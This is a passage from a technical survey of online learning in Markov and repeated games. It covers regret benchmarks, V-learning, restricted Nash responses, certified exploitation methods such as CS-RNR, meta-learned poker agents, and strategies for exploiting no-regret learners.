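Other games stay hard even when the learner sees every action. Liu, Wang and Jin proved a lower bound of order $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$ for an opponent who picks at random, before each episode, from $H$ policies that the learner doesn't know and that depend only on the current state. A single fixed policy is just as hard to play against if it depends on the history of the episode. The opponent can then choose each next state with probabilities that depend on everything so far, and the learner learns nothing from seeing the opponent's action beyond what that state is.

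They also asked how much it would help if the opponent revealed its whole policy after each episode.

| Learner competes with | Opponent chooses from | Regret if it sees only actions | Regret if it also sees policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies without memory | Any policies | Exponential in $H$ | Order $\sqrt K$ |
| All policies, including those with memory | A small set of policies | Exponential in $H$ | Order $\sqrt K$ |
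| All policies, including those with memory | Any policies without memory | Exponential in $H$ | Exponential in $H$ |

Once the learner knows which policy its opponent played, it can estimate how well each of its own policies would have done, including ones it didn't play. The algorithm for the first row keeps a weight on every policy and raises the weights of those that would have done well. Its regret grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. For the $2^{20}$ strings of the lock, that is a factor of about 4, compared with about 1,000 for a learner that has to try them one by one.

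The proof for the last row uses a game in which both players choose 0 or 1 at each of $H$ steps, and the learner scores only by matching the opponent's final choice. If the opponent chooses at random, the learner expects to score in 500 of 1,000 episodes. With $H=20$, there are 524,288 possible sequences for the opponent's first 19 choices, so few of them occur twice. A policy with memory, chosen in hindsight, could therefore make the right final choice after almost every sequence and score nearly 1,000 times. The regret is about 500 even though no learner could have expected to score in more than half the episodes, so the lower bound reflects a weakness of the benchmark more than of learners.

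Computation is a further obstacle. Liu, Wang and Jin studied a case that is very favourable to the learner. The learner knows the rules, and its regret is measured only against memoryless policies. The opponent picks at random from a short, known list of such policies and reveals each choice afterwards. Even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee regret of the form $K^{1-c}$ times a polynomial in the size of the game, with $c>0$, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised solution. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic problem about satisfying many conditions at once, as the search for the best policy against the whole list.

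### Competing with the minimax value

Tian and colleagues therefore settled for a weaker goal, Nash-value regret, which compares the learner with the minimax value of the game:

$$\operatorname{NR}_K=\sum_{k=1}^K\big[V^*(s_1^k)-V^{x_k,y_k}(s_1^k)\big],$$

where $s_1^k$ is the state in which episode $k$ starts. In the lock game, the opponent could always have sent the learner to a dead room. The minimax value is therefore the reward for failing, and even a learner that never opens the lock has no Nash-value regret.

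When the learner sees the opponent's actions, an optimistic algorithm related to minimax Q-learning achieves Nash-value regret of order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. For the case where the learner can't see those actions, Tian and colleagues used V-learning, which doesn't need a table of action pairs, and proved a bound of order $K^{2/3}$. This bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, so it is no worse against several opponents who act together.

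V-learning runs a separate bandit algorithm in every state. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues analysed a version that divides the visits to each state into epochs:

1. Each value $V_h(s)$ starts at $H-h+1$, the most that the learner could still earn from step $h$.
2. On each visit, the state's bandit algorithm picks an action. If the learner earns $r$ and moves to $s'$, the algorithm records $r+V_{h+1}(s')$ as that action's payoff.
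3. At the end of the epoch, $V_h(s)$ becomes the average payoff over its $n$ visits plus a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, up to the starting value.
4. The bandit algorithm starts again from uniform play, and the next epoch is longer by a factor of $1+\eta$.

None of these steps uses the opponent's action. The bandit algorithm's guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs, so it also holds when the opponent's policy changes. The margin makes the values optimistic, meaning that with high probability they never fall below the benchmark. Regret is then at most the gap between the predicted rewards and the learner's expected rewards, which the learner can estimate from the rewards it receives.

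The factor $\eta$ controls how quickly V-learning forgets. With $\eta=0.1$, the latest epoch contains about 9% of all visits to the state, and with $\eta=0.01$ about 1%. A small $\eta$ keeps the values up to date, but each value rests on fewer visits, and the bandit algorithm has to start again more often. Apart from factors for the size of the game, the regret bound is

$$\eta C+\sqrt{K/\eta},$$

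where $C$ measures how much the opponent varies its policy.

### A benchmark that depends on the opponent

Nash-value regret sets a low standard against a weak opponent, since a learner can meet it without exploiting any mistakes. Liu, Luo and colleagues replaced the minimax value with an empirical Nash value, which restricts the opponent in each state to the policies it actually used there:

$$V^{\text{emp}}_h(s)=\max_x\min_{y\in\{y^1_h(\cdot\mid s),\dots,y^K_h(\cdot\mid s)\}}\mathbb E_{a\sim x,\,b\sim y}\Big[r+V^{\text{emp}}_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

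Empirical Nash-value regret is the difference between $V^{\text{emp}}_1(s_1^k)$ and the learner's expected reward in each episode, summed over episodes. It is never smaller than Nash-value regret, and it equals external regret if the opponent never changes its policy.

Suppose the pursuer at the fork faces an evader who runs left 70% of the time in the first 50 runs and 60% of the time in the next 50. Guarding left catches the evader with probability 0.69 in the first set and 0.62 in the second. The empirical Nash value is 0.62, so the new benchmark is 62 captures over the 100 runs. The minimax benchmark is 58.2 captures, and the best fixed policy in hindsight would average 65.5. If the evader instead runs left 40% of the time in the second set, the two habits lie on either side of the equilibrium, and the empirical Nash value drops to the minimax value of 0.582.

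To define $C$, let $y^*$ be the opponent's best defence among all mixtures of the policies it used. Then

$$C=\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{h=1}^H\operatorname{TV}\big(y^k_h(s^k_h),\,y^*_h(s^k_h)\big),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. With habits of 70% and 60%, the evader's best defence is the 60% habit, so $C=50\times0.1=5$. A single large switch halfway through can make $C$ proportional to $K$, even though such an opponent is easy to follow. Liu, Luo and colleagues therefore also count $L$, the number of policy switches plus one. Their final algorithm needs to know neither number, and its regret is of order

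$$\min\big\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\}.$$

The table gives the two parts of this bound for a million episodes, without constants, logarithms or factors for the size of the game.

| Opponent | $C$ | $L$ | $\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3}$ | $\sqrt{LK}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Makes four large switches | 500,000 | 5 | 8,900 | 2,200 |
| Changes slightly in every episode | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
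| Changes a lot in every episode | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,900 | 1,000,000 |

The algorithm gets the smaller of the two numbers by restarting V-learning. It begins with $\eta=1/H$, which suits a fixed opponent, and tracks the gap between predicted and actual rewards. If the gap grows larger than a fixed opponent could plausibly cause, the opponent must have switched, so the algorithm raises an alarm and starts a fresh copy. After four alarms, it tries one copy with an $\eta$ a quarter as large, in case the opponent keeps changing. If that copy fails too, it allows 16 alarms and then reduces $\eta$ to a sixteenth of its original value, and so on.

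The table leaves out large factors. In a game with ten steps, 100 states and five actions, the bound for a fixed opponent after a million episodes is about 7 per episode, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the maximum total reward per episode is 10.

### Why V-learning lags behind

The worst-case rate was still $K^{2/3}$, while the best known lower bound was $\sqrt K$. The same researchers closed this gap in November with *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which proves a bound of order $\sqrt K$ on empirical Nash-value regret against any opponent. They also proved that epoch V-learning with a fixed $\eta$ can't beat $K^{2/3}$.

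An average over all past rounds is slow to reflect new losses. If a state at the second step gives the learner a loss of 0 for 990,000 rounds and then 1 per round for the last 10,000, its running average is still only 0.01 at the end. Over those last 10,000 rounds, the bandit algorithm at the first step receives a total estimated loss of about 50, when the actual loss is 10,000. Averaging over only the latest $W$ rounds limits the extra loss from this delay to about $W$, but relearning from noisy data then adds about $K/\sqrt W$ over $K$ rounds. These two losses are equal at $W=K^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 here.

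The new algorithm scores predictions by the results of whole episodes. It keeps a list of possible value tables, each with its own policy, and shifts weight towards tables whose predictions fit what happened. In each state, it mixes their policies so that the feedback there stays in line with the total loss. But the list can contain up to $(HK+1)^S$ tables for $S$ states. With ten steps, ten states and a million episodes, that is about $10^{70}$ tables, far too many for anyone to run the algorithm. Nobody yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the $\sqrt K$ rate.

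Liu, Wang and Jin's lower bound shows that external regret can stay high for exponentially many episodes even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. In their introduction, Liu, Luo and colleagues call low external regret well established in this setting, but the guarantees they cite are for Nash-value regret.

### Opponents who would have reacted differently

External regret does not account for the opponent's reactions, so it can be very misleading against the pursuer described earlier, which always guards the branch the evader last took. If the evader alternates branches, the capture rate is 0.3 and the pursuer guards each branch half the time. Against those same pursuer moves, always running right seems to have a capture rate of $(0.2+0.8)/2=0.5$. But if the evader had always run right, the pursuer would have guarded right, and the true rate would have been 0.8.

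Policy regret takes this reaction into account. If $f_t$ is the rule by which the opponent chooses its policy in episode $t$, then

$$\operatorname{PR}(T)=\max_x\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[V^{x,\,f_t(x,\dots,x)}-V^{x_t,\,f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)}\Big].$$

The first term is the payoff the learner would have earned by playing $x$ from the start, with the opponent responding to it. Against the copying pursuer, the best fixed policy is to run left with probability $5/11$, for a capture rate of about 0.573. If the opponent plays a best response to each policy, the first term is the minimax value, and policy regret equals Nash-value regret.

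*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) works out when a learner that sees the opponent's actions can keep policy regret low. It can't do so against an opponent with unlimited memory, because such an opponent can base all its later play on the learner's first policy, and a learner that chose badly can never make up for it. Even if the opponent remembers only the learner's last $m$ policies, the learner may need a number of episodes exponential in $H$ if the opponent's response rule can change.

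An opponent's response rule can be too hard to learn even if it is fixed and has limited memory. The opponent may respond to two nearly identical policies in unrelated ways, and play badly against only one policy. The learner may then have to try every policy to find it, and with two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora address this by assuming that the opponent is consistent, meaning that its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do in that state and step. In the same example, this reduces the number of responses to learn from $2^{100}$ to about 200. If the opponent also has bounded memory and a fixed response rule, policy regret falls to order $\sqrt T$. After each change of policy, the opponent can still be reacting partly to older policies for $m-1$ episodes, so for $m>1$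 the algorithm plays each policy for a long stretch and ignores the data from the first $m-1$ episodes. The algorithm also has to search through exponentially many policies, and its guarantee weakens if some states are hard to reach.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for an opponent who pursues its own interests. But a pursuer that plays a best response over several steps can violate it. Suppose the evader runs left at the fork 60% of the time, and each branch leads to a further chase if the evader escapes. If the pursuer catches half of all escapees on either branch, guarding left at the fork gives an overall capture rate 0.03 higher than guarding right. If the evader becomes careless further along the left branch and the capture rate there rises to 0.8, guarding right is better by 0.06. The pursuer's best response at the fork changes even though the evader's policy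 there stays the same.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* replaces exact consistency with smoothness, which means that a small change in the learner's expected action changes the opponent's response only slightly. It proves a $\sqrt T$ rate for policy regret, with a matching lower bound, in games where the players see only part of the state, and extends the result to memories that fade geometrically. However, smoothness excludes any opponent who plays exact best responses at even one decision point, because such responses switch abruptly.

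### Comparing with strategies that react

A single fixed policy can also be too weak a comparison. An evader that runs left with probability $5/11$ has almost no policy regret against the copying pursuer, yet alternating left and right would have cut the capture rate from 0.573 to 0.3. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines repeated policy regret for one-move games played many times. The comparison strategy may react to earlier rounds and change over time.

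Their motivating example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game that isn't zero-sum. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When both players keep external regret low, their average play converges to mutual defection, worth 0.2 to each in this version. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 each. Their strategy has high external regret, because defecting looks profitable if we assume the other player would have kept cooperating, but it has low repeated policy regret.

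Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that a learner can keep this regret low only if the comparison strategy changes slowly and both that strategy and the opponent's have imperfect memory. Restricting strategies to the last few rounds isn't enough, because players can store older information in their own moves. For example, the pursuer could choose its first guard according to the evader's first move and then repeat its own last guard forever. The pursuer would need to remember only one round, but the evader's first move would still affect the whole game.

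They therefore require the influence of old rounds to fade exponentially, at a rate set by a parameter $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.5$, if two histories agree on the last ten rounds, the probability of any action can differ between them by only about 0.05% of its value. If the opponent also changes its strategy slowly, the learner can treat the last $M$ rounds as the state of a Markov game. Against a pursuer that copies the evader's last branch nine times in ten, $M=1$ is enough, and the evader can hold the capture rate to about 0.36 by always taking the branch it didn't take last time. Longer memories quickly make the number of states unmanageable, since ten rounds at the fork have about a million possible histories.

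Magnetic mirror descent, a regularised method used in self-play, has this kind of fading memory. With a regularisation strength of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the influence of an old payoff halves about every 70 rounds. Plain multiplicative weights gives every round equal weight, so these guarantees don't cover an opponent who uses it, though a learner who knows the opponent's update rule may be able to exploit it.

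## Exploiting a weak or learning opponent

Minimax play at the fork catches the evader 58% of the time, whatever the evader does. If the evader always runs left, a pursuer that always guards left catches it 90% of the time. But once the evader notices and switches to the right, that pursuer's capture rate falls to 20%. Over 100 runs, always guarding left beats minimax play only if the evader runs left in at least 55 of them. Any attempt to earn more than the minimax value is a similar bet on how the opponent will behave.

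### Opponent models

An opponent model is an estimate of the opponent's policy based on its observed play. The simplest models count actions. If the evader has run left 14 times in 20, the model predicts that it will run left 70% of the time. Many programs add one imaginary observation of each action, which gives 68% here and keeps every action's predicted probability above zero. In poker the opponent's cards often stay hidden, so programs count public actions in broad categories, such as how often the opponent raises in the first betting round.

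Playing a best response to such a model can be a poor choice. At the fork, the best response is to always guard left once the estimated probability that the evader runs left exceeds 6/11, or about 54.5%. Against an evader that runs left 55% of the time, this raises the capture rate by only 0.003, but it makes the pursuer as exploitable as it would be when responding to an evader that always runs left. The estimate may also be wrong. An evader that runs left half the time still produces 14 or more left runs in 20 about 6% of the time, and always guarding left catches it with probability 0.55, which is worse than minimax play.

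An exploitable opponent need not be weak in general. Attackers have beaten even very strong Go programs after training against frozen copies of them.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and others introduced the restricted Nash response in 2007 to limit the damage from a wrong model. As Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) explain in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, the learner assumes that the opponent follows the model $\hat y$ with probability $p$ and otherwise plays freely, knowing what the learner assumes. The learner's policy is then

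$$x_p=\arg\max_x\Big[p\,V^{x,\hat y}+(1-p)\min_y V^{x,y}\Big].$$

With $p=0$ this is minimax play, and with $p=1$ it is a best response to the model.

Suppose the model predicts that the evader always runs left, and the evader follows the model with probability $p$. Each increase of 0.1 in the pursuer's probability of guarding left, above the equilibrium value of 4/11, gains 0.05 against an evader who follows the model and loses 0.06 against one who is free to choose its strategy. The increase is worthwhile if $0.05p>0.06(1-p)$, or $p>6/11$. The pursuer therefore always guards left when $p$ is above 6/11 and plays its equilibrium strategy when $p$ is below it.

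A best response to a blend of the model and equilibrium play would be much less cautious. With $p=0.1$, the blended evader runs left 59% of the time, so the pursuer would always guard left. In the restricted game, the free evader knows about the model and compensates by running left only 49.5% of the time. The overall rate is then 6/11, so the pursuer gains nothing by leaving equilibrium.

The fork has only one decision, so the response jumps from one extreme to the other. In poker the learner can deviate in only some situations, starting with those where it gains the most for the least added exploitability. The best achievable gain therefore rises steeply at first and levels off as the learner accepts more exploitability. Johanson and others showed that restricted Nash responses trace this curve as $p$ varies.

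Some deviations carry no risk. In an example from Milec and colleagues, a tic-tac-toe player can open in the centre or in a corner, and perfect play leads to a draw either way. If the modelled opponent answers the corner badly, the corner is the better opening for any $p$ above zero. A move that beats the modelled opponent but loses to a perfect one is better than a safe draw only if $p$ is above 0.5.

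Computing a restricted response normally requires the whole game tree. Programs for larger games look only a few moves ahead, and earlier restricted-response methods assumed perfect play beyond that point, so they couldn't plan for the opponent's later mistakes. In Milec and colleagues' algorithm, ABD, each player chooses from a short list of complete strategies when the search reaches its limit. Where the search has the opponent follow the model, ABD uses the model itself.

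They tested this on a version of Battleships with one single-cell ship per player on a two-by-two grid. The opponent always shot at the top left corner last, so a player who hid its ship there could win every game. The older method averaged the minimax value of 0.25 per game when it looked one or two opponent moves ahead, and found the winning placement only when it looked three ahead. ABD found it with a search depth of one. In Leduc poker, however, the short lists of strategies were too limited for ABD to recover an unexploitable policy at any setting of $p$.

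### CS-RNR: checking each policy before playing it

The best choice of $p$ differs between opponents, and a fixed $p$ doesn't put a fixed limit on exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, introduced a method that adjusts $p$ during play and measures every new policy before using it. They call it CS-RNR, for confidence-scheduled restricted responses. It has four steps:

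1. **Detect.** The program groups similar decisions and tracks how often the opponent takes each action in each group. It keeps a confidence interval for each frequency, built so that the program can check it repeatedly without raising the error rate. An action counts as a deviation only if its whole interval lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency.
2. **Solve.** The program builds a cautious model from the confirmed deviations and computes a restricted response at one of seven levels of $p$, from 0 to 0.9.
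3. **Certify.** It computes an exact best response to the resulting policy, which gives the policy's exploitability.
4. **Deploy.** It plays the policy only if this exploitability is within a set budget. Otherwise it discards the policy and stays at, or falls back to, a lower $p$.

Suppose the opponent should raise 30% of the time and the interval for its actual rate runs from 48% to 72%. The model then has the opponent raising 18 percentage points too often, the smallest excess that fits the interval, although 30 points is the better estimate. In sessions of 800 hands, the program repeats the four steps at six checkpoints and raises $p$ by at most two levels each time.

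The second step of CS-RNR uses a slight variant of Johanson's restricted response, called a data-biased response, in which the opponent mixes between following the model and playing freely at every decision. In Johanson's original, the opponent does one or the other for the whole hand.

The guarantee comes from the third step, which checks the policy against every possible opponent. On any hand, the program's expected result is at least the minimax value minus the budget, apart from a small numerical error in the value. This holds even if the opponent knows the policy and adapts to it. The check doesn't use the opponent model, so a bad model can make the program miss chances to exploit the opponent without affecting the guarantee.

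But the budget applies to each hand, so a learner with a budget of 0.15 chips could lose 120 chips over 800 hands and still stay within it. An earlier method by Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) is stricter because it risks no more than the learner has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

### How much the budget buys

Li and Huang first measured the trade-off with a perfect model. In a favourable case, where the opponent in Leduc poker calls far too often, a restricted response with $p=0.5$ achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Against an opponent close to equilibrium, the budget allowed almost no gain.

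In the main test, the program played 24 scripted opponents and had to learn about them during play. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each session, and the most exploitable policy each method used.

| Method | Gain in chips per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of all hands, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
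| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Yes-or-no rule | 0.034 | Not certified |

The yes-or-no rule plays the equilibrium, tries a suspected exploit 10% of the time, and switches to a full best response once these trials have made enough money. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as this rule. The rule lost money against three opponents because its trials never established whether the exploit worked, and each trial cost some money.

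CS-RNR gained only 8% more than a fixed $p$ of 0.5, which is a tougher comparison than the yes-or-no rule. Most of the benefit over that rule therefore seems to come from the restricted response itself. The schedule mainly ensures that the program stays within the budget. A fixed $p$ of 0.5 happened to stay below 0.15, but in a smaller test a fixed $p$ of 0.7 reached 0.248.

The result for playing a best response in half of all hands shows why the method of mixing matters. A best response to a nearly perfect opponent is an extreme policy, like always guarding left against the evader that runs left 55% of the time. A learner that plays it in half of all hands is still about half as exploitable as one that always plays it.

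Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands against opponents designed to exploit the program, 12,000 in each of three games: Leduc, a larger Leduc with five card ranks, and Liar's Dice. One opponent computed an exact best response whenever the program changed its policy. Another played badly as bait and then attacked. In Leduc, the bait cost CS-RNR 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same program without a budget. No hand violated its certificate. Since the certificate is already an exact worst case, this mainly shows that the software works as intended.

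The method's main weakness is slow detection. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations per group. Of 12 Leduc opponents with small errors spread over many decisions, CS-RNR acted against one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. In the five-rank game, three opponents had flaws worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, but CS-RNR gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the relevant situations came up too rarely.

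Certification also limits the method to small games. An exact best response takes about three milliseconds to compute in Leduc. In larger games, a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, which can't certify that the policy is safe.

### Training agents to adapt

CS-RNR solves a new game whenever its model of the opponent changes. Meta-learning instead trains an agent in advance against many different opponents, until it has learned a general way of adapting to new ones. Some meta-learning methods, such as MAML, adjust the network's weights when the agent meets a new task. Two recent poker agents keep their weights fixed and use a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to process a record of earlier play. They adapt because this record changes from hand to hand.

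Caen and colleagues' StratFormer trains in two phases. In the first, it plays an equilibrium policy while learning to predict the opponent's actions. In the second, it learns to imitate a mixture of the equilibrium policy and the best response to each training opponent. The weight on the equilibrium is 0.35 for a perfect opponent and falls to zero for opponents with an exploitability of at least 0.40 big blinds (poker's standard unit of betting) per hand.

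Against 12 new opponents in Leduc poker, StratFormer earned on average 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player. Much of this came from one extremely aggressive opponent, against which it earned 0.821 more than the equilibrium player. Against the other 11, the average gain was only 0.041. It did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium player against an opponent who called a little too often. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds, a mistake an agent can make even when it predicts its opponent's actions correctly.

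*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a poker agent against strong past versions of itself, a broader store of older versions, and simple weak policies. One part of the agent's network summarises each finished hand, and another reads the summaries. In Leduc poker, the agent earned 1.10 big blinds per hand against the weak policies from training and 1.16 against new ones. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of past hands from the same trained agent, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52. So about half of the winnings came from adapting to the particular opponent, and the rest from a style of play that beats weak players in general.

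The gains are larger than StratFormer's partly because the opponents were much cruder. One folded 95% of the time when it could, and another always called. Nearly all kept the same policy throughout, so the tests provide little evidence about opponents whose policies change.

Neither agent has a safety guarantee. Both papers tested their agents against an equilibrium player. StratFormer lost 0.050 big blinds per hand, while AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc. This test can miss serious weaknesses because an equilibrium opponent doesn't change its play to punish mistakes. At the fork, for example, a pursuer that always guards left does as well against an equilibrium evader as one that plays minimax.

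### A budget for a whole session

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee from CS-RNR's. The program starts from a fixed policy near equilibrium, called the anchor, and has a budget for how far it may stray from it over a whole session. At every decision, the program measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and the anchor and subtracts it from the budget. When the budget runs out, the program plays the anchor.

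Before deviating, the program estimates both the risk of the deviation and what the same budget could earn later. In a test where the best opportunities came late, it had enough budget for 78% of them, compared with 63% for a version that ignored later opportunities. The program also compares the opponent's recent play with its longer-term habits and returns to the anchor if they differ too much. In Leduc, the program took an average of 8.9 hands to become profitable again after an opponent changed style, compared with 17.6 for StratFormer and 28.2 for a restricted Nash response.

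If the total result of a session always lies between $-U$ and $U$, a budget of $B$ ensures that the program's expected result differs from the anchor's by at most

$$U\sqrt{2B}$$

against the same opponent. This can be a very loose limit. With the usual Leduc stakes, a player can lose at most 13 chips per hand, or 1,300 in 100 hands. A budget of 0.02 then allows a difference of 260 chips, or 2.6 per hand, while CS-RNR's limit was 0.15 per hand.

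Hu and colleagues therefore measured exploitability separately. SafeAdapt-Poker scored 0.0264, its anchor 0.0163 and StratFormer 0.0516. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Li and Huang's, since a plain best response scored only 0.156 in Hu and colleagues' tests but up to 6.11 chips in Li and Huang's Leduc tests. SafeAdapt-Poker's low score is encouraging for the policy tested, but the method doesn't guarantee a similar score in other sessions or against other opponents.

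### Matching pennies against a known learning rule

Most of these models assume that the opponent has stable habits. An opponent who keeps learning may have none, but anyone who knows its learning rule can predict its next policy. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies how much an exploiter can gain from this knowledge when the opponent uses multiplicative weights.

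In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The exploiter wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ, so the value of the game is zero. Under multiplicative weights, the opponent shows each side with probability proportional to $e^{\eta h}$, where $h$ is the total that side would have earned so far.

At the start the totals are equal, so the opponent shows each side half the time. The exploiter shows tails and earns zero on average. Heads would have earned the opponent 1 and tails $-1$, so in the next round it shows heads with probability

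$$\frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ this is 0.55. The exploiter now shows heads and earns $\tanh(\eta)$ on average, or about 0.0997. The opponent's totals are then equal again, so the exploiter can repeat the cycle. Over 1,000 rounds it earns about 50 points in a game whose value is zero.

The exploiter doesn't need to know $\eta$ to do this. But alternating makes the exploiter completely predictable, and an opponent that recognised the pattern would win all 1,000 rounds.

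### Why the opponent's regret caps the gain

The opponent's best single action in hindsight would have held the exploiter to at most the value of the game per round. The opponent's actual losses exceed this amount by no more than its external regret, so

$$\text{exploiter's total}\le T\,V^*+\operatorname{Reg}_T.$$

In the example, the exploiter showed heads and tails equally often, so the opponent would have broken even by always showing the same side. The opponent's regret is therefore about 50, which accounts for the exploiter's whole gain.

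For an opponent with $m$ actions and payoffs between $-1$ and 1, Assos and colleagues' results limit the gain above $TV^*$ to

$$\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

With two actions, 1,000 rounds and $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 56.9. In matching pennies, the first term cannot be gained, which lowers the limit to 50, so alternating is almost the best plan.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove more generally, in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, that if the opponent's average regret in a constant-sum game goes to zero, so does the exploiter's average gain above the value of the game.

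### Continuous time and the order of play

If the opponent updates continuously, the exploiter gains nothing by varying its policy. Define

$$\Phi(h)=\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i e^{\eta h_i}.$$

The slope of $\Phi$ in the direction of $h_i$ is the probability $y_i$ that the opponent plays action $i$. So $\Phi$ grows at the rate $\sum_i y_i\dot h_i$, which is also the rate at which the opponent earns rewards. The exploiter's total is the negative of the opponent's, which gives

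$$\int_0^T\text{exploiter's payoff}\,dt=\Phi(h(0))-\Phi(h(T)).$$

The final totals $h(T)$ depend on how much time the exploiter spent on each action but not on the order of the actions. A constant policy therefore earns as much as any changing plan with the same average, so some constant policy is always optimal. In matching pennies, the optimal constant policy is to show each side half the time, which earns nothing.

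When the game is played in separate rounds, alternating works because the opponent can't respond until the round is over. Its policy is always one round behind, and the exploiter can gain more when the opponent updates in larger steps. Playing the best constant policy also earns at least as much in separate rounds as in continuous time.

Finding this constant policy is a convex optimisation problem that standard methods can solve efficiently. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) corrected the original running-time estimate, which had omitted how the running time grows with the length of the game.

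### The opponent's choice of step size

In April 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the analysis from multiplicative weights to the whole "follow the regularized leader" family. They found that the exploiter can earn extra in two ways, one worth more when the opponent's steps are small and the other when they are large.

An exploiter that plays its equilibrium policy throughout can profit while the opponent is still learning to avoid bad actions. Suppose the evader at the fork could also stand still, which leads to certain capture. An evader using multiplicative weights starts by choosing each of its three actions a third of the time. Against an equilibrium pursuer, left and right both lead to capture with probability 0.582, and the evader gradually stops standing still. In continuous time, the pursuer makes a total of

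$$\frac{\ln(3/2)}{\eta}\approx\frac{0.41}{\eta}$$

extra captures, or about 4 with $\eta=0.1$ and 41 with $\eta=0.01$. In a long enough game, it makes no difference how bad standing still is, because the evader abandons a worse action proportionally faster. In general, this surplus is of order $1/\eta$ and grows with the number of bad actions. If every action is a best response to the exploiter's policy, there is no such surplus.

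The exploiter can gain a surplus of order $\eta T$ by alternating between two policies that average to its equilibrium policy but reward different replies from the opponent. At the original fork, the pursuer can guard left with probability 8/11 in one run and never in the next, which averages to the equilibrium probability of 4/11. Against an evader with $\eta=0.1$, this adds only about 2 captures in 1,000 runs to the 582 expected from equilibrium play.

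Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternating works in most games with random payoffs. If each side has ten actions, a suitable pair of policies exists with probability of about 99% or more. However, the guaranteed surplus includes a factor of $1/(nm)^6$ for $n$ and $m$ actions, which is $10^{-12}$ for a ten-by-ten game. The theorem therefore shows how the surplus grows but gives no useful estimate of its size.

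The opponent's choice of step size is a trade-off between the two kinds of surplus. Small steps keep it on bad actions longer, and large steps make it easier to lead back and forth. The sum of $1/\eta$ and $\eta T$ is smallest when $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$, and the total surplus is then of order $\sqrt T$. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the earlier limit is lowest at $\eta\approx0.037$, where it is 37 points instead of 57. The opponent can't prevent exploitation entirely, but its average loss per round shrinks as the game gets longer.

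The choice of regularizer also matters. With a quadratic penalty, the opponent stops playing a bad action after a finite time. With multiplicative weights, the action's probability never reaches zero, so the opponent loses an amount that grows without limit, though only logarithmically, as it approaches a best response.

### When rewards are not strictly opposed

The regret cap depends on one side's loss being the other's gain. In general-sum games, where this need not hold, an exploiter's extra earnings can grow in proportion to $T$ even if the opponent has no external regret. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn per round by publicly committing to a policy and letting the other side best-respond. In a zero-sum game, this is the minimax value.

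In the following game, each cell gives the exploiter's payoff and then the opponent's.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter plays up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Exploiter plays down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter wants to play down while the opponent plays C. But if the exploiter commits to playing down more than half the time, the opponent's best response is B, so the Stackelberg value is zero.

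Suppose instead that the opponent always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, as multiplicative weights mostly does. The exploiter plays up for 500 rounds, and the opponent settles on A. The totals are then 50 for A, $-500$ for B and 0 for C. When the exploiter switches to down, A keeps its lead for 50 rounds. C then leads for the remaining 450 rounds, because B's early losses keep its total below C's. The exploiter earns 2 points in each of those 450 rounds, for a total of 900.

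The opponent ends with a total of 0. No single action would have earned it more, so its external regret is zero. But it would have done much better by playing B whenever it played C. Its swap regret, which measures this kind of loss by comparing its total with what it could have earned by replacing each action with another wherever it was used, is 450.

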